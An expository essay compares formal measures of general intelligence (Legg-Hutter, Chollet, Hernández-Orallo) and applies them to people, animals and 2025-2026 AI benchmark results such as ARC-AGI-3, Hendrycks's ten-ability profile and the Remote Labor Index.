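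| Environment | *K* (bits) | Weight | *V* for the chess program | *V* for the simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Slide | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.001** | **0.24** |

The learner scores more than 200 times as high as the chess program. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue would score low, because it would miss even the most trivial patterns outside chess.

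The measure captures the intuition that a narrow expert is not very general, but only by giving complicated tasks almost no weight. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe chess, then mastering the game adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to an agent's score, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. Yet much of what impresses us about people happens in complicated environments. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

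Complicated environments are also not always difficult. An environment could contain enormous detail and still give the full reward whatever the agent did. Legg and Hutter deliberately weight environments by how long they take to describe, not by how hard it is to succeed in them.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. If a program could, a short program could use it to search for an environment with a *K* of more than a billion bits and print the first one it found. That short program would be a description of the environment far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

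Legg and Hutter reply that they were defining intelligence, not designing a test, and that scientists can improve their tests while keeping the definition. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a test based on the definition. They generated random programs in a very small programming language, used each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards that agents earned. This sampling produces short programs more often, so simple environments automatically count for more. The result is an estimate that depends on both the programming language and the sample.

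### Who chooses the reference machine?

The dependence on a language is a more serious problem than the difficulty of calculating the score. Suppose the reference machine has the rules of chess built in, so that one bit is enough to describe chess, while the two buttons take five bits and the slide takes seven. The agents have not changed, but the chess program now scores 0.5 and the simple learner about 0.03.

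Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Changing the machine can alter *K* by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. But *K* is an exponent in the formula, so a translation program of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any behaviour a computer could follow, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. On that machine, a very short program produces an environment that works normally while the agent sticks to the chosen behaviour, but stops all rewards for ever as soon as the agent departs from it. A similar choice of machine can make AIXI, the ideal planner that Hutter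 had designed, score close to zero.

One of their constructions shows how the choice of weights can make generality look all-or-nothing. They put 99.9 per cent of the weight on an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward for ever or to none. With these weights, every possible agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. A researcher who used them would find a sharp line between two groups of agents that came entirely from the weights.

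No sensible person would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter call the ones in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they could simulate one another, but he proved that this method gives no definite answer. Requiring a machine that is easy to describe doesn't solve the problem, because researchers would have to describe it in terms of some other machine, which they would also have to choose.

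*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. Simplicity helps people choose between explanations, but it is much less clear why a mind should get less credit for coping with a complicated city than for pressing two buttons in turn.

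### Skill relative to what the learner started with

Chollet's formula for skill-acquisition efficiency compares the skill a learner reaches with the information it needed to get there. In simplified notation, a learner's intelligence is

*I* = Avg [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

The average covers all the tasks in a chosen *scope*. For each task, *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and *ω* is the value we place on solving it. The sum covers every course of experience that brings the learner to that level, and *p* is the probability of each course. The other three symbols are all fractions of the same quantity, the length of the shortest program that can do the task:

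- *P*, for priors, is how much of that program the learner already has at the start.
- *E*, for experience, is how much relevant information the learner receives along the way that it has not yet absorbed. A slow learner who needs to hear something five times pays for it five times, so *E* can be greater than 1.
- *GD*, for generalisation difficulty, is how much of the program would still be missing if we combined what the learner had at the start with the simplest program that gets everything right in training.

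Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner is told that the point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true. One of the simplest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero". The next point, at −0.1, is true, so this rule fails. A learner that had remembered both points and given the new one the label of the nearer point would have been right. A learner may therefore have to keep information it has not yet needed in order to handle something new.

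Suppose Ana and Ben learn to drive equally well. The shortest program for driving at that level is 1,000 bits long, and both start with 200 bits of it, so *P* is 0.2. An hour of practice gives either of them 20 bits of relevant information that they haven't yet absorbed. Ana needs 40 hours, or 800 bits, and Ben needs 120 hours, or 2,400 bits, because he has to hear much of it more than once. Carla, who grew up driving tractors, starts with 700 bits and needs only 15 hours. For simplicity, *ω* and *θ* are both 1, and all three are certain to succeed.

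| Learner | Hours | *P* | *E* | *GD* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.50 |
| Ben | 120 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 2.6 = 0.19 |
| Carla | 15 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.20 |

The three drive equally well. Ana scores more than twice as high as Ben because she reached the same skill with a third of the practice. Carla learned fastest, but she scores much lower than Ana because she had less left to learn and the driving test differed less from what she already knew.

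This way of counting suits a definition of intelligence as the ability to learn, but has odd results for animals. A foal would earn little credit for standing soon after birth, because most of that skill is inborn. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, it would get full credit for whatever the skill achieved. They also argue against judging intelligence by the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This objection applies only partly to Chollet's main formula, which counts information, not energy or brain tissue. Legg and Hutter's measure also favors fast learners indirectly, because a slow learner misses rewards while it is still learning.

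Chollet's formula has the same practical problem as theirs. It uses the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can calculate in general. He meant it as a guide for designing tests, and did not claim it was the one true definition of intelligence.

### From the formula to a test

Chollet used these ideas to build a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the test-taker has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. To make the comparison between people and machines fair, the puzzles are supposed to need only knowledge that humans have from birth or soon after. Chollet lists four kinds of such knowledge, about objects, the goals of others, small numbers and simple geometry. He also says a fair comparison needs a shared set of tasks and a fixed level of skill.

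Results on ARC support his distinction between skill and efficiency. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. But that comparison is based on cost, and a system might be cheap to run because its training was long and expensive.

A later version of the test consists of small interactive environments that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures *action efficiency*, the number of moves a person or system needs to solve an environment the first time they encounter it. If people typically need 30 moves and a program needs 300, the program has reached the same skill but used ten times as many moves. Counting moves is practical and gives people and machines a common scale. It also reflects risk, since each move in an unfamiliar place might be harmful.

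But the number of moves leaves out *P*, the part of the denominator in Chollet's formula that represents what the player knew beforehand. A program that had practised on thousands of similar games could need very few moves, much as Carla needed few lessons. The designers keep the scoring environments private, so a program can't practise on them, but it can still practise on similar ones.

The narrow range of tasks is a further weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that language models' scores on ARC had only a limited relation to which models people preferred or how well the models did practical tasks. This is a good reason not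 to choose a model for office work by its ARC score, but it is weaker evidence against ARC as a measure of learning, because a model can do familiar office tasks well using what it already knows.

Chollet says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. It is a contradiction only if "general" has to mean "universal". They propose judging an intelligence by how quickly it adapts to new tasks and how wide a range of them it can learn, and both of these come in degrees. They are closer to Chollet on what to measure than their criticism suggests.

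### Success plotted against difficulty

Chollet's formula gives one number for how efficiently a mind learns, and Legg and Hutter's gives one for how much it achieves. Neither number separates breadth from depth. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues sort tasks by difficulty to measure the two separately.

For each level of difficulty *h*, let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of tasks at that level that an agent solves. Plotting *ψ* against *h* gives a curve that usually falls from left to right. The agent's capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve:

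Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

The next quantity, *M*, counts each success in proportion to its difficulty:

*M* = ∫ *h* × *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

The *spread* of the curve, *S*, and the agent's generality, Γ, are then

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/*S*

Suppose one agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. The area under its curve is 5 and *M* is 12.5, so *S* = √(25 − 25) = 0. A second agent solves half of all tasks up to difficulty 10. The area under its curve is also 5, but *M* is 25, so *S* = √(50 − 25) = 5. A third agent fails every task up to difficulty 5 and solves every task from 5 to 10. The area is again 5, but *M* is 37.5, so *S* is about 7.1.

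| Agent | Capability Ψ | Spread *S* | Generality Γ | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Solves half of everything up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Solves only tasks from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

The last column uses a version of the measure that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so that they could compare different tests.

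An agent has infinite generality if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it. That level can be low, so an agent that solved every task up to difficulty 0.1 and nothing else would have infinite generality. Such an agent is predictable, because if it can solve one task, it can solve every easier one.

In *I.G*, an earlier report on the same measure, Hernández-Orallo (2018) interprets *M* as the effort behind an agent's successes, if the difficulty of a task stands for the effort it takes. In that case, the first agent in the table used 12.5 units of effort, and the second needed twice as much to reach the same capability. An animal with a small brain, or a program with limited computing time, will get the most successes for its effort by covering the easy tasks first. This could lead evolution to favour generality without any sudden change in how minds work.

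Generality in this sense differs slightly from the range of tasks a mind can deal with. The two are connected, because an agent that can't do any task in some field, such as music, will fail even the easy ones and its curve will spread, but only if the test includes that field. A chess program tested only on chess puzzles, from very easy to very hard, could get a perfect score for generality.

### What the curves look like for people, rats and machines

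Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to several existing sets of results and some new ones. They gave 496 people a test of 23 mazes, where the aim is to collect as many dots as possible along the way. The average rescaled generality was 0.31. About 13 per cent of people scored below zero, meaning they tended to fail easier mazes and solve harder ones. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

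In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete series of letters. Legg and Hutter give an easy example, *a, d, g, j*, which continues with *m*, and a harder one, *a, a, z, c, y, e, x*, which continues with *g*. The harder one alternates between two series, one moving backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards two letters at a time. The designers set the difficulty of each series by the length and running time of the shortest program that could produce it.

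People's average generality on this test was 0.45, and the more capable people tended to be slightly more general. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet were very capable, but less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed this pattern and failed easy ones that followed a different pattern, a kind of narrow expertise that an average score would hide.

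The team also used results from a study of object recognition, in which people, macaques and six artificial neural networks had to match a distorted picture to the right object. People had both the highest capability and the highest generality. On the easiest pictures, people and monkeys always scored above 60 per cent, while none of the networks did so consistently. The networks date from 2018 or earlier, so we can learn little about current systems from this comparison. On one set of computer-generated tasks, however, the machines were more general than the people.

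Ten rats had to remember up to 72 odours and pick out the new one each time. Their curves were nearly flat, meaning that a rat might fail with a few odours to remember and succeed with many, so their generality was low. The low score may reflect inconsistency in the rats, but it may also arise because the number of odours is a poor measure of how hard the task is for a rat.

Across nearly all the tests, the more capable individuals were no less general. This counts against the idea that minds must become less general to become more capable, at least within these tests. But each test covered a single kind of problem, so we can't infer from the results whether a person who is good at mazes can also learn to cook. The results do show that researchers can measure degrees of generality, in this restricted sense, for a single individual, which they can't do with *g*.

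### The scale of difficulty

Dhar and colleagues recommend that researchers measure the generality of language models instead of asking how intelligent they are. They start with a model's average expected success on tasks drawn from a chosen collection. They acknowledge that this average could be the same for a model that fails only trivial tasks and one that fails only the hardest, so they also sort tasks by difficulty. Their approach doesn't require deciding what intelligence is, but researchers must still decide which tasks go into the collection.

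Sorting tasks by difficulty also requires choosing a scale. Hernández-Orallo's report notes that an agent's capability changes if we stretch the scale, even if the tasks stay in the same order. The first two agents in the table both had a capability of 5. If we square each difficulty, the agent that solved everything up to 5 now solves everything up to 25, and has a capability of 25. The agent that solved half of everything up to 10 now solves half of everything up to 100, and has a capability of 50. If we use square roots instead, the first agent's capability is about 2.2 and the second's is about 1.6. So which agent has the higher capability depends on the scale, even though each agent still solves the same tasks.

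The first agent remains perfectly general when we stretch the scale, because its curve still drops straight from 1 to 0. Perfect generality is therefore a more robust finding than any particular amount of capability. But real agents' curves never drop that sharply, and their generality scores do depend on the scale.

Researchers can base the scale on something physical, such as the number of steps in a maze or the amount of distortion in a picture. When they have nothing like that, they can count how many other people or machines fail each task. But then an agent's score depends on who else took the test, which is the problem with *g* that the measure was designed to avoid.

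### Scoring a person in an eruption

The three measures can give very different results for the same behaviour. Surviving an eruption would hardly count on Legg and Hutter's measure. Describing a volcano, a town and its people would take a very long program, so that environment has practically zero weight, and a person's score would depend almost entirely on much simpler situations. Luck would not count either, because *V* is the reward an agent can expect, not the reward it happens to get, so the prisoner at Saint-Pierre who survived because he was locked in a thick-walled cell would not score higher for it.

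Chollet's formula gives a higher score to people who succeed with little prior knowledge, such as the crews who cooled the lava on Heimaey. The engineers at Grindavík 50 years later may have learned just as quickly, but they already knew more of the solution, so the same success would earn them a lower score. People at Herculaneum would get no score for this task, because the formula counts only experience that leads to the required skill, and they died before they could gain any.

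To use Hernández-Orallo's measure, we would first have to rank the problems of an eruption by difficulty, perhaps starting with getting under cover, then keeping a way out of the house, then slowing a lava flow. Someone who dealt with all the easy problems and none of the hard ones would be general but not very capable. Pliny the Elder showed the opposite pattern, since he knew a great deal about nature but was nearly trapped in his bedroom.

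Even that order of difficulty depends on who is facing the eruption. A volcanologist might find it easier to recognise the signs of a pyroclastic current than to calm a frightened household, while a village priest might find the opposite.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) judges six definitions by criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought a definition of a vague everyday idea can be more or less useful but not simply right or wrong. For Carnap, a definition should be close to the ordinary idea, exact, fruitful for science and simple. Biologists, for example, improved the idea of a fish when they stopped including whales. Chen proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from the prediction. This fits eruptions well, since a correct forecast doesn't help someone who doesn't act on it. But a person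 with a boat can benefit more from a forecast than an equally clever person without one, so a tester would have to decide whether to count the boat.

Some comparisons give the same result under almost any choice of tasks and weights. If one person does at least as well as another on every task in a list, and better on some, they will come out ahead however we weight the tasks. This never happens across all computable environments, because, as Leike and Hutter proved, whenever one agent beats another somewhere, there is also an environment that rewards the loser and punishes the winner. It is common on shorter lists. An adult will normally beat a five-year-old at every task in a school curriculum. A person will beat a rat on nearly any list people would think to draw up, though perhaps not on a list of smelling tasks. With two adults like Ana, who can mend engines, and Ben, who can swim, who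 comes out ahead depends on the list.

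## Can one number say how general a mind is, and where do AI systems stand?

Generality could have degrees even if minds can't all be ranked on a single scale. If Ana keeps her old skills and learns first aid, she becomes a little more general, and we can tell this without a formula. Writers who accept that generality has degrees often also assume that every mind has a place on one scale, with mice near the bottom, people further up and perhaps machines above them.

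Suppose we score Ana and Ben from 0 to 10 on four skills.

| | Cooking | Engine repair | Swimming | First aid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana last year | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Ana now | 7 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben now | 6 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Ana has improved at three skills and got worse at none, so she comes out ahead of where she was last year as long as each skill counts for something. She and Ben have the same average, but Ana leads by 5.6 to 4 if engine repair counts double, and Ben leads by the same margin if swimming does. Mathematicians call this arrangement, in which some pairs have a definite ranking and others don't, a *partial order*.

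General intelligence can be a matter of degree even if some pairs of minds can't be ranked against each other. To rank everyone on a single scale, we would need either a good reason to choose one set of weights for the different abilities, or abilities so closely correlated that the weights hardly matter.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the common picture of AI progress is wrong because no single line runs from narrow programs through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But there is no natural way to sort and weight the great many goals and environments, so generality is a "massively multidimensional matter of degree".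 A researcher could choose some weights and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but equally plausible weights would give a very different number.

They also object to human level as a milestone, partly because people keep moving it. Early in 2026, for example, Todd pointed out in *Do we already have AGI?* that the best models could not finish a children's Pokémon game. By July a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That win doesn't affect Todd's other reasons, such as that models were worse than experts at original research and at running a company.

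Using human level as the standard also favours whatever our species does well. People learn to speak easily but struggle with abstract logic and can hold very little in mind at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that judging a machine by the tasks we favour may be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for being poor at echolocation.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds like ours *familiar* and AI *strange*. A strange intelligence can be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and it can make mistakes that hardly any person would make. For example, researchers can alter a photograph in ways nobody can see and cause an image-recognition program to mislabel it completely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a mistake reveals only a blind spot, much as optical illusions do in people, although it would put the program far below us if all minds were ranked on a single scale.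 They also think a machine's high IQ score is weak evidence of what else it can do, because skill at IQ puzzles may go along with other abilities in people, but that is a fact about one species.

Ngo had replied to this kind of argument years earlier, in the interview with Filan. He mentioned a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which makes fun of the idea that no machine could be larger than a human because size has several dimensions, such as height, width and weight. Ngo thought treating intelligence as a single quantity was a good first approximation. He pointed out that people used energy on a huge scale in the industrial revolution before physicists had a precise concept of it, and he hoped for a similar advance in understanding intelligence. He also observed that bigger and faster brains seem to get better at many things at once.

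A cargo ship is bigger than a person because it is larger in every dimension. But a garden hose is longer than a horse and much lighter, so it makes little sense to ask which is bigger. The comparison with size therefore supports a partial order, in which only some pairs can be ranked. This is a good reply to the claim that a machine could never be plainly more intelligent than a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to making that claim, since they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from us. But we would need to compare the profiles of abilities of AI and people to tell whether they are currently more like the ship and the person or the hose and the horse.

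### Ten abilities and a total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to draw up such a profile. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. They chose ten of the broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. A tester gives the AI system tasks like those psychologists use to test people.

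| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every row, so it would come out ahead under any weights that count the abilities in which it improved. But how close it came to a person depends on the weights. It scored 36 out of 40 (90 per cent) on the first four abilities and 21 out of 60 (35 per cent) on the other six, so only a tester who cared mostly about the first four would have called it nearly human. If we multiplied the scores instead of adding them, on the grounds that a mind needs all ten abilities,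 GPT-5 would get zero, because it scored zero on at least one of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one choice among many and warn that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 per cent overall and still be unable to store a single new memory, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. Their scale also stops at the level of a proficient adult, so the total can show only how far a system falls short of that level. A model that knows far more history than any historian gets no extra credit for it.

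As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had published scores only for these two models. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, so the 57 per cent figure mainly serves to illustrate the method.

The zero for storing memories is the most striking result. A language model's internal connections stay fixed after training, so it can't use yesterday's conversation unless another program adds the text to its input. Developers compensate by giving models very long inputs or letting them search through files. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength makes up for a weakness, and expect them to fail on work that takes days or weeks to understand. But a workaround may be good enough for many jobs, just as a person with a poor memory can get a lot done with a good notebook.

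### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the set of small interactive games described earlier, tests how quickly a player can learn something unfamiliar. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. When the test came out in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs it, reported that people scored 100 per cent and the best AI systems 0.26 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two models released soon afterwards scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent.

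Six months later, AI systems were scoring close to the maximum on the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in September. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent.

These models also learned the games in few moves. ARC Prize had asked about 500 members of the public to play and, for each level, calculated the median number of moves among those who finished. Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But its best run cost nearly $19,000, enough to pay people at ARC Prize's rates for about 1,000 completed games.

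In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In another set-up, where it could also write and run programs, it played a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added the rules of combat, modelled how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is much more like Beth studying a map of her new town than like Alice memorising her turns.

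ARC Prize found that once a model had worked out how a game behaved, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. It calls this a more "binary-like pattern" than it had expected, since it had thought that even a successful model would need far more moves than a person. The pattern resembles a child suddenly realising how counting works, but the threshold is within a single game, and a model that has worked out one game may still fail to work out the next.

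ARC Prize does not consider Astra a general intelligence. The foundation's games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike much of life. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation plans to release a new test in early 2027 that will require players to come up with new ideas.

### The same model with a better memory

Scores on these games depend heavily on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model can keep notes between moves but loses the rest of its reasoning. Another set-up keeps that reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long.

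| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI had raised the problem in July. By then GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, yet it scored only 7.8 per cent on these simple puzzles. No leading model had got past the first level of one game. OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning, and the model then solved all six levels of that game. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize answered that it uses a standard set-up to compare companies' models fairly.

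A person playing these games doesn't lose their train of thought after every move, so the results with the reasoning kept are a fairer comparison with people. But ARC Prize's view that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes is also reasonable. The choice of set-up affects which model is ahead as well as by how much. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up but loses to it when the reasoning is kept. We can't say how general a model is without saying what help it had, and the same is true of people and their tools and teachers.

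### A famous proof and ordinary jobs

Faisal reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. It concerns the zeros of a certain function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

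The same generation of models does much worse at paid work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and reviewers judge whether its work is at least as good as the human professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra on about 21 per cent, although Astra had learned nearly every unfamiliar game and solved nearly every research-level mathematics problem.

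We would assume that a person who had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis could prepare a decent set of drawings with a few months' training, but we can't infer this about a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect this difference.

The index compares the agent with a specialist in each field, so 41.3 per cent does not measure how far AI falls short of any one person. Few architects can also animate a film, and anyone who tried all the projects alone would probably fail most of them. Even a second architect would not always match the first, so the human level is not 100 per cent either. Today the model covers a wider range of jobs than any individual, but a person has the advantage of being able to choose almost any one of these jobs and learn to do it well in a few years.

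### Why AI scores rise together

If a model's abilities all rose and fell together, one number could describe it fairly well despite these examples. Several studies have looked for a general factor in AI test scores, as Spearman did in people's, and found a strong one. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that a single factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put it at 75 per cent for 156 models and ten tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put it at 79 per cent for recent leading models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put it at 90 per cent for 19 models and five tests.

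These percentages are higher than in people partly because of which models the researchers compared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two companies each release one model a year, and one company always does better at mathematics and the other at writing.

| Year | Model | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
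| 2024 | A | 25 | 15 |
| 2024 | B | 15 | 25 |
| 2025 | C | 55 | 45 |
| 2025 | D | 45 | 55 |
| 2026 | E | 85 | 75 |
| 2026 | F | 75 | 85 |

Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing. Across all six models, however, the two scores have a correlation of 0.92, and a single factor, which mostly reflects the year of release, accounts for 96 per cent of the variation. Similarly, among children aged four to sixteen, the taller ones would know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, even though they don't reflect a single ability.

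Shared training could have the same effect within a single year. Developers train their models by similar methods on much of the same text, and they compete on the same tests. A company that can afford more computing power and data will improve its model at history, law and programming at once. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two studies which found that many of a model's abilities closely follow the amount of computing used to train it. Those abilities might have nothing else in common. Schooling has a somewhat similar effect in people, but what people read overlaps much less than the text used to train models.

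The choice of tests also matters. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities* acknowledges that its tests were rather similar, which would inflate the factor, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* concludes that many popular tests measure much the same thing. The statistical method can also inflate the factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis, which some of these studies used, treats all variation in scores as shared, including variation caused by accidents such as a badly worded question. The number of factors can change with the models and tests used. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one study from 2023, which found a single factor, with another that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

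Even a strong general factor leaves much of the variation in test results unexplained. Across 17 tests, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between how two tests rank the same models. Squaring this gives 0.53, so models' ranks on one test typically account for only about half of the variation in their ranks on another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one dimension described results on 39 tests well, but it also identified a second pattern in the remaining variation, which it called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

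Individual models can fall far from the line. On ARC-AGI-2, the earlier version of the test with printed grids, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4. GPT-5.6's set-up probably explains part of that gap, but OpenAI's better settings only tripled its score. R&D World reported that Astra led on ARC-AGI-3 in September but came third on a broader index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

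Comparing AI with people raises another problem, familiar from *g*. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, so this ability would not influence a factor drawn from models like these. A model could then top every index and still lack an ability that nearly every person has.

Ngo's approximation works quite well for comparing AI models with each other, especially models a year or more apart. For comparing AI with people, Chilson and Schwitzgebel have the better case at present. Like the hose and the horse, Claude Fable 5.2 and a good architect are each better at some things, so their ranking depends on how much weight we give each task. This could change, because the weights would no longer matter if a later system did better than people at everything we cared to list.

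### New to a machine that has read nearly everything

Earlier we distinguished what is new to a person from what is new to their culture. The two are much closer for a language model, because its training includes a large share of what people have written. A textbook proof that each student sees for the first time is already familiar to the model. A problem is usually new to a model only if nobody has written about it, which is a stricter standard than we apply to people in an examination.

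The proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets this standard, since nobody had written one before. But mathematicians had published a great deal about the problem, including partial results and failed approaches, and any human who proved it would have relied on that work too.

It is harder to say how new the ARC games are. ARC Prize hides its scoring games, but companies can train on similar ones, and The Decoder has described how they tune their systems to the logic of ARC. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) warned of new kinds of contamination. In one case, a Google model was shown ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as plain grids of numbers. Its reasoning mentioned the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, although nobody had told it which test it was taking. Its training data had evidently included ARC puzzles, though not necessarily these ones.

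A result from the 2026 competition shows how much a model can gain from practice on one kind of puzzle. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million adjustable connections, tiny by current standards, scored 35.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 after its developers trained it from scratch. A year earlier, the best commercial model had scored 37.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is rough. But nobody would call the small model a general intelligence, so a moderate score on this test can't be good evidence of one.

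The best results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to dismiss. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, based on an open-source language model, that scored 75.6 per cent. It tries a few moves, forms a hypothesis about the rules and tests it. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful programs in files it can consult later. Nobody trained its internal connections on the test games, so whatever it learned about a particular game is in its notes. It did benefit from earlier training, and one version was also trained through reinforcement learning, but people also come to these games after years of playing others.

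New games like these are made of familiar parts, such as objects, walls and things that move. A player who works out the rules is combining old ideas in a new way, as the household at Stabiae did with its pillows. The player does transfer knowledge, but to a situation that is only moderately different. Chollet and colleagues concluded in January that AI reasoning was limited by how well a model's knowledge covered the subject. If that is still true, models can deal with new problems mainly in fields they already know. As their training comes to cover nearly every field, this limit will matter less in practice, and problems that could reveal it will be harder to find.

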